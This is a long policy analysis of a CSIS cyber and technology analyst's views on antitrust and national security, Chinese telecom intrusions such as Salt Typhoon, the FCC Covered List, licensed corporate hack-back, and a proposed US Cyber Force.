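If officials accepted only the cybersecurity claim, the government could still ask for a sale but insist on a long handover and a buyer with a strong security team. If they concluded that a sale would seriously damage American AI, the government could ask for data sharing instead. Data sharing has risks too, so officials would have to assess which companies could safely receive the data.

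The judge would still decide the remedy. Mehta had no such assessment when he refused to order a sale of Chrome, partly because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal contracts and partly because he expected a sale to be messy and risky. Brinkema also thought that behavioural remedies were enough. The Google cases therefore offer weak support for Pearl's proposal, because the courts had already prevented the harm he worries about. An assessment might have saved the government years of arguing for break-ups it didn't get, but only if its findings had been against them. Online advertising is also not a foundational technology, unless the term covers every business that helps pay for AI research.

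Timing is another difficulty. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Pearl wants an assessment done before the government commits itself, but one done then would have missed most of AI's later effects on the search market, and officials would have had to repeat it before choosing a remedy. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement is already too slow for technology markets. Two extra reviews could make it slower, though strict deadlines would help.

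### Why Pearl thinks scale matters

During the Cold War, governments owned many of the most important technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Pearl argues that power now depends much more on commercial companies, which produce the leading AI models, chips and networks. These companies have high fixed costs, long product cycles and close ties with their customers and suppliers. A company that sells around the world can therefore invest more and pull further ahead. If the government breaks up such a company or blocks an important acquisition, its foreign customers may move to a Chinese competitor, and the company may never win them back. Pearl adds that American companies need those customers because China's home market is much larger than the American one in many product categories.

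The argument is most convincing for equipment that is expensive to replace. A phone company that has built its network with Huawei's equipment will probably keep it for years. Advertisers can move their budgets much faster, so it is weaker for the business at issue in Brinkema's case.

The argument also applies to chip exports, although Pearl has not published a view on that. If foreign customers are hard to win back, export controls that keep Nvidia out of China do similar harm, as Huang has argued for years. But buying Nvidia's chips makes a Chinese AI company stronger, while a European company that uses Google's products doesn't threaten the United States. Pearl would need to explain how he weighs Nvidia's lost sales against the computing power that China would gain. His own rule would help here, because Nvidia should also have to show which American capability suffers when it can't sell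 a particular chip.

The editors of the Chinese exposition also point out that companies could claim a strategic loss in most antitrust cases, and that the argument from market size to strategic capability lacks a specific mechanism. Pearl's demand for a causal chain partly answers the first criticism, since vague claims would fail. It doesn't answer the second, because he asks companies to explain the mechanism in each case and relies on officials to recognise a bad explanation.

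Large companies can also be bad for national security. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that relying on a few big technology companies reduces competition and therefore innovation. It adds that their business in China gives Beijing leverage over the United States and encourages them to censor themselves.

DeepSeek soon became part of this dispute. Supporters of strict enforcement argued that China was innovating more because it had cracked down on its technology giants, according to ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025). ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, replied that Beijing had punished Alibaba because its founder, Jack Ma, defied the Communist Party, and that American startups need large companies for computing power and as possible buyers. DeepSeek's success doesn't settle much either way. It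 grew out of a hedge fund, which suggests that newcomers matter, but OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers too and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Pearl accepts that neither a concentrated market nor a fragmented one is inherently better for national security. But his procedure is mostly a check on whether enforcement would do harm. The company under investigation has a strong incentive to argue that it would, while nobody is responsible for arguing that leaving a monopoly alone would be worse. He could fix this by having security officials assess the harm from both enforcement and inaction, and hear from the company's competitors.

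### Who decides when the findings conflict

The proposal's biggest gap is that it doesn't specify who decides when the competition analysis favours a break-up but the security assessment opposes it. The Huxiu exposition also points this out.

Cullen O'Keefe studied about a century of American antitrust cases and found that presidents often helped reconcile economic and security concerns. He also found that economic concerns had gained weight over time when the two conflicted. In 1981, for example, the Defense Department urged the Justice Department to drop its case against AT&T because the armed forces depended on the company's network. The Justice Department continued the case, and AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982.

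The aftermath of the AT&T break-up shows how hard such assessments are. Long-distance calls became cheaper as new companies competed for customers. AT&T kept its equipment business until 1996, then spun most of it off as Lucent, which later declined and merged with a French competitor. The United States now has no large maker of mobile network equipment, which is one reason Huawei worries people like Pearl. The break-up may have contributed, but so did Lucent's own mistakes, and nobody in 1981 could have predicted this outcome with much confidence.

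Giving the decision to the president today would make it hard to keep politics out. In September 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Trump had already allowed chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. The White House could bargain over antitrust cases too, and a security finding would give it a respectable reason to drop one. Publishing an unclassified version of each finding would at least let judges and competitors assess that reason.

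The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has taken a narrower approach. It examines how security affects facts that competition authorities already assess, such as which competitors a company faces or whether its justification for its conduct is sound. It does not treat security as a separate goal of competition law, so authorities don't have to reconcile a finding on competition with one on security. But this approach would miss a serious strategic loss that had no effect on competition, which is the kind Pearl wants the government to notice.

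Less than three weeks after Pearl's essay, CSIS published another answer, Surnow's (2026) *National Security and Competition Policy*. It recommends a two-test standard to determine the security implications of an antitrust action and whether they justify going beyond the consumer welfare standard, under which a company's conduct is judged by its effect on consumers. A formal standard would be harder to interpret loosely than Pearl's condition that a concern be real and compelling. Who applies it would still matter, because the NSC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same two findings.

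## Chinese intrusions and US cyber defense

In autumn 2024, American media reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into US telecommunications companies, in a campaign Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon. Pearl has published little about these intrusions and more about how the government should respond to hacking in general. His boldest idea is that the government should license private companies to hack the attackers.

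### What the hackers took

Laura Galante, a former senior intelligence official for cyber threats, told the House committee on China that the hackers had breached at least nine major US telecoms companies. In his December 2024 Senate testimony, *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, Lewis said the campaign had affected more than two dozen countries. He thought it would let China see the US government's secret wiretap orders to phone companies, and so learn which Chinese agents the United States had detected. The hackers also reportedly got call records, calls and text messages from prominent Americans. Lewis suspected that they might have left malicious code for later sabotage, as Chinese hackers had done in other critical infrastructure during an earlier campaign, Volt Typhoon.

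It is unclear whether the Chinese hackers are gone from US telecom networks. AT&T and Verizon said in late December 2024 that they had secured their networks. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that T-Mobile had "chopped a cable" to expel Chinese hackers, according to a Hoover Institution news digest. But the public evidence consists largely of the companies' own assurances.

China may also have had an easier way in. The House committee alleged in August 2026 that three banned Chinese telecoms firms, including China Mobile, had never left American networks, according to FDD's *Salt Typhoon* page. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a think tank that favours a hard line on China.)

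### Trade talks and penalties

By December 2025, the Trump administration had paused its plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), which cited the Financial Times. Officials feared that sanctions would damage the trade framework the two countries had agreed in October. Under that framework, China was to crack down on fentanyl ingredients, buy American farm products and keep selling rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. But holding back could suggest to Beijing that hacking has few consequences.

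Pearl told Axios that "we've made ourselves into a big target" and that it would be "unfortunate" if the pause was more than a short-term, tactical decision. He partly defended the administration, saying that earlier presidents had also toned down their criticism of China during economic talks and that the government could still indict individual hackers, restrict visas or launch its own cyberattacks.

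These alternatives have weaknesses. Chinese hackers can ignore an American indictment as long as they stay at home, and a cyberattack could upset the talks as much as sanctions would. The precedent is also less reassuring than Pearl suggests. *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025), from CNAS, another think tank, criticised Trump for apparently not confronting Xi Jinping about hacking, weeks after news broke of a Chinese intrusion at F5, a security company that serves 85% of Fortune 500 firms. The paper called this silence a presidential pattern. If every president holds back to protect the next deal, the restraint becomes long-term.

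In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure. The victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Justice Department. But the administration had weakened American defences the year before. In November 2025 the FCC voted to roll back telecoms security rules prompted by the Salt Typhoon hacks, and CISA, the government's main civilian cyber agency, lost more than a third of its staff that year.

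On 30 June 2026, CNBC cited Pearl in an article headlined "China-linked actors target more than technology as AI competition with U.S. intensifies". CSIS lists only the headline, not his comments. Technology companies are still a major target. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against them to hackers linked to China, although CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

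### The FCC Covered List

The trade truce has not stopped the FCC from restricting Chinese equipment. In *Small Agency, Big Reach*, Zhou (2026) suggests that the administration prefers to use the FCC because the Commerce Department's stronger tools could provoke China and hurt American companies.

The FCC's main tool is the Covered List. In *The FCC Covered List* (October 2026), Pearl and Badgi describe how the list has grown from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign-made technology, and ask what this means for national security, American businesses and supply chains.

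The FCC adds equipment to its Covered List only after Congress or a national security body has determined that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. New models then can't get the FCC authorisation required to import or sell them in the United States, and phone companies can't spend certain federal subsidies on them. People can generally keep using devices they already own. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption called Conditional Approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The law firm adds that the newer bans formally apply to every country, but that most observers think China is the target.

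The FCC has also sought to tighten restrictions on listed firms. In April 2026 it proposed ending their automatic permission to provide telecoms services between US states (FCC, 2026). In June it moved to bar imports of their older models, which they could still sell if the FCC had approved them before the listing, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

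Security and economic policy are hard to separate in the newer listings. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, describes the list as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" that works quickly and is hard to undo in court. On 23 March 2026, for example, the FCC effectively banned all new foreign-made consumer routers, three days after agencies convened by the White House found that they posed a risk. Wallsten (2026) objected in *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* that the FCC had neither asked for public comment nor published a cost-benefit analysis.

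The age of a home router may matter more to its security than the country where it was made. The routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked were mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates, and both brands are American.

Power inverters connect solar panels to the grid. In August 2026, following a new finding by the Department of War, the FCC (2026) took inverters that qualify for a tax credit off the list. Qualifying for the credit is a poor test of whether someone can hack an inverter, unless the tax rules also screen out risky suppliers.

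Project DISCO, a technology trade group's blog, argues that equipment made in an allied country does not pose the same risk as equipment made in China. The group estimates that the FCC's recent restrictions based on place of manufacture could cost American industry and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. Its members would pay some of that, but the objection is sound. A ban on all foreign products makes sense as a way to bring factories home, but a security policy should distinguish between Taiwan and China.

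### Letting companies hack back

US law generally forbids a company from breaking into someone else's computer, even to recover its own stolen files. In *Should the United States Adopt a "Hack-Back" Cyber Strategy?*, a written CSIS debate, Pearl argues that the government should allow some companies to do so.

Pearl thinks the police can't solve the problem because the internet lets hackers attack from abroad, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea protect those who do. Hacking also takes little training or money, and a country with a large population can put many people to work on it. He challenges his opponents to name any period when the government of an open society came close to dealing with the harm hacking does to ordinary people.

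His proposal would let victims hire federally accredited cybersecurity firms. A firm would first have to prove its technical skill, including its ability to identify the right attacker, and set aside money or buy insurance to compensate bystanders. It might also have to show officials its evidence before each operation. If it harmed innocent people, it could face lawsuits, fines and the loss of its accreditation.

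Alexander Klimburg, a non-resident associate of Pearl's program, argued against licensing companies to hack their attackers. Hackers usually control their attacks from a computer they have hijacked, so a company that hits back may damage another victim's system. If it recovers stolen files, it may find a competitor's secrets among them. The evidence about who is responsible is often circumstantial, and some attackers pose as others. Klimburg also believes that licensed hacking would break international law, which obliges states to prevent unlawful acts from their territory. He would rather expand cooperation between police and companies. In 2023, for instance, the FBI broke into the network of the Hive ransomware gang and recovered the keys that victims needed to restore their systems.

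Pearl calls the danger of escalation speculative and says that hacking back could just as easily deter attackers. He wants to try it and change course if the results are unacceptable. But the US government can cancel a licence more easily than it can undo Chinese retaliation. Requiring firms to show officials the evidence first would prevent some mistakes, but Pearl says only that the government "could" require this. His argument is strongest for ordinary cybercrime, where small victims often get no help. It is weaker for Salt Typhoon, because a Chinese intelligence service would hardly stop spying on American leaders after a private firm wiped one of its servers.

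In August 2026 Trump adopted a more cautious version, telling the Justice and Homeland Security departments to set up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on and attack cybercriminal groups. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* that this is not hacking back, because companies need the government's express permission. One blogger, in *Is this hack-back or cyber letters-of-marque?*, reads the memorandum as protecting foreign intelligence services but allowing attacks on groups with no proven government ties. It would therefore probably not let a company go after Salt Typhoon. Pearl's plan goes further, since he blames four governments for most attacks and would at most require companies to notify officials.

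Pearl's colleagues Nikita Shah and Emily Harding wrote in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether it works. They joined Pearl and Williams on the podcast in October 2026 to discuss hacking back.

### A separate Cyber Force

The US military has no separate service for cyber operations. The Army, Navy and other services each recruit and train their own specialists and lend them to Cyber Command, which runs the operations. In June 2026 a commission set up by CSIS and FDD recommended a new Cyber Force of about 30,000 people that would take over recruitment and training, while Cyber Command would still run operations. MeriTalk reported that the commission believes the new service could begin work within 12 to 18 months without disrupting current operations.

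Supporters hope a single cyber service would reduce staff shortages and end confusion over who is responsible for what. But it would need its own bureaucracy, and it could leave the other services short of experts to protect their ships, aircraft and bases. The Pentagon could try better pay and longer cyber postings first.

Pearl seems to have been an organiser of the commission. CSIS's *Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation* page names him without explaining his role. When CSIS announced the project in 2025, he said he looked forward to "working with the commissioners", which suggests he was not one. CSIS's *Building America's Cyber Force* shows that he was scheduled to give five minutes of opening remarks at the launch of the findings. His deputy, Williams, had a bigger public role and helped present the results to the press, as FDD's *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation*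 (2026) shows.

Pearl appears to support creating a Cyber Force. In the 2025 announcement, he wanted recommendations for "implementing a Cyber Force" that would make the military effective in both offence and defence, so he was already asking how to build one. But the commission proposed the size and timetable. A Cyber Force would do little to keep hackers out of phone companies, which run their own networks.

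### AI for attackers and defenders

AI helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic found evidence that China had used the company's model to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign, according to Axios. Defenders can use similar models to find flaws before attackers do. Anne Neuberger, President Biden's former deputy national security adviser for cyber, also promotes AI-enabled "digital twins", according to CSIS's description of her podcast appearance. Digital twins are software copies of real systems, such as a power grid, on which defenders can safely rehearse an attack.

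Finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it. A phone company has to test each update and may have to interrupt service to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the company hasn't fixed yet. Carol Kuntz, who discussed her report on the subject with Williams in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, argues that powerful models alone are not enough.

Pearl has no traceable argument of his own about Chinese intrusions and US cyber defense. CSIS's *Cybersecurity* page lists a summer 2026 event, "The Future of AI-Driven Cyber Defense". Pearl and Williams interviewed Melissa Stone, a retired brigadier general, about AI and intelligence work for CSIS's *The Future of Intelligence*.

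### Old equipment and weak passwords

Many security specialists would start by fixing basic security weaknesses. Punishing one attacker does little to stop the next if networks remain easy to enter. American and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the Salt Typhoon hackers had had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, which companies could have patched. In one case, Neuberger told reporters in December 2024, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers. An article in The Washington Times (2024) warned that ageing systems give attackers openings. Lewis estimated that major phone companies spend 3–5% of their IT budgets on security, compared with 6–12% at major banks.

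Lewis accepts only part of this argument. He told the Senate that better defences would stop weaker attackers but that China had the resources to get in anyway, so he wanted penalties as well as FCC security rules. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, also recommends stronger networks and harsher consequences for China. Neuberger emphasises defence more and argues that deterrence must depend on resilience.

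Pearl does not reject basic security measures, and he helped launch the Cyber Trust Mark, which rewards manufacturers for building safer devices. But in his essay on hacking back, he argues that cross-border connections undermine open societies' ability to protect their systems, so he would probably agree with Lewis that patches and passwords aren't enough. He hasn't said whether basic measures or those that go beyond them should come first.

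Phone companies should put basic security first. Patching protects against both Chinese spies and ordinary criminals, and it doesn't endanger a trade deal. The FCC rules, since repealed, gave the government a way to require such measures. Lewis had thought that approach could be useful if the agency designed it carefully. Pearl spent ten years at the FCC and could probably explain well what should replace the rules, but the Axios article that mentions their repeal quotes him only on sanctions and retaliation.
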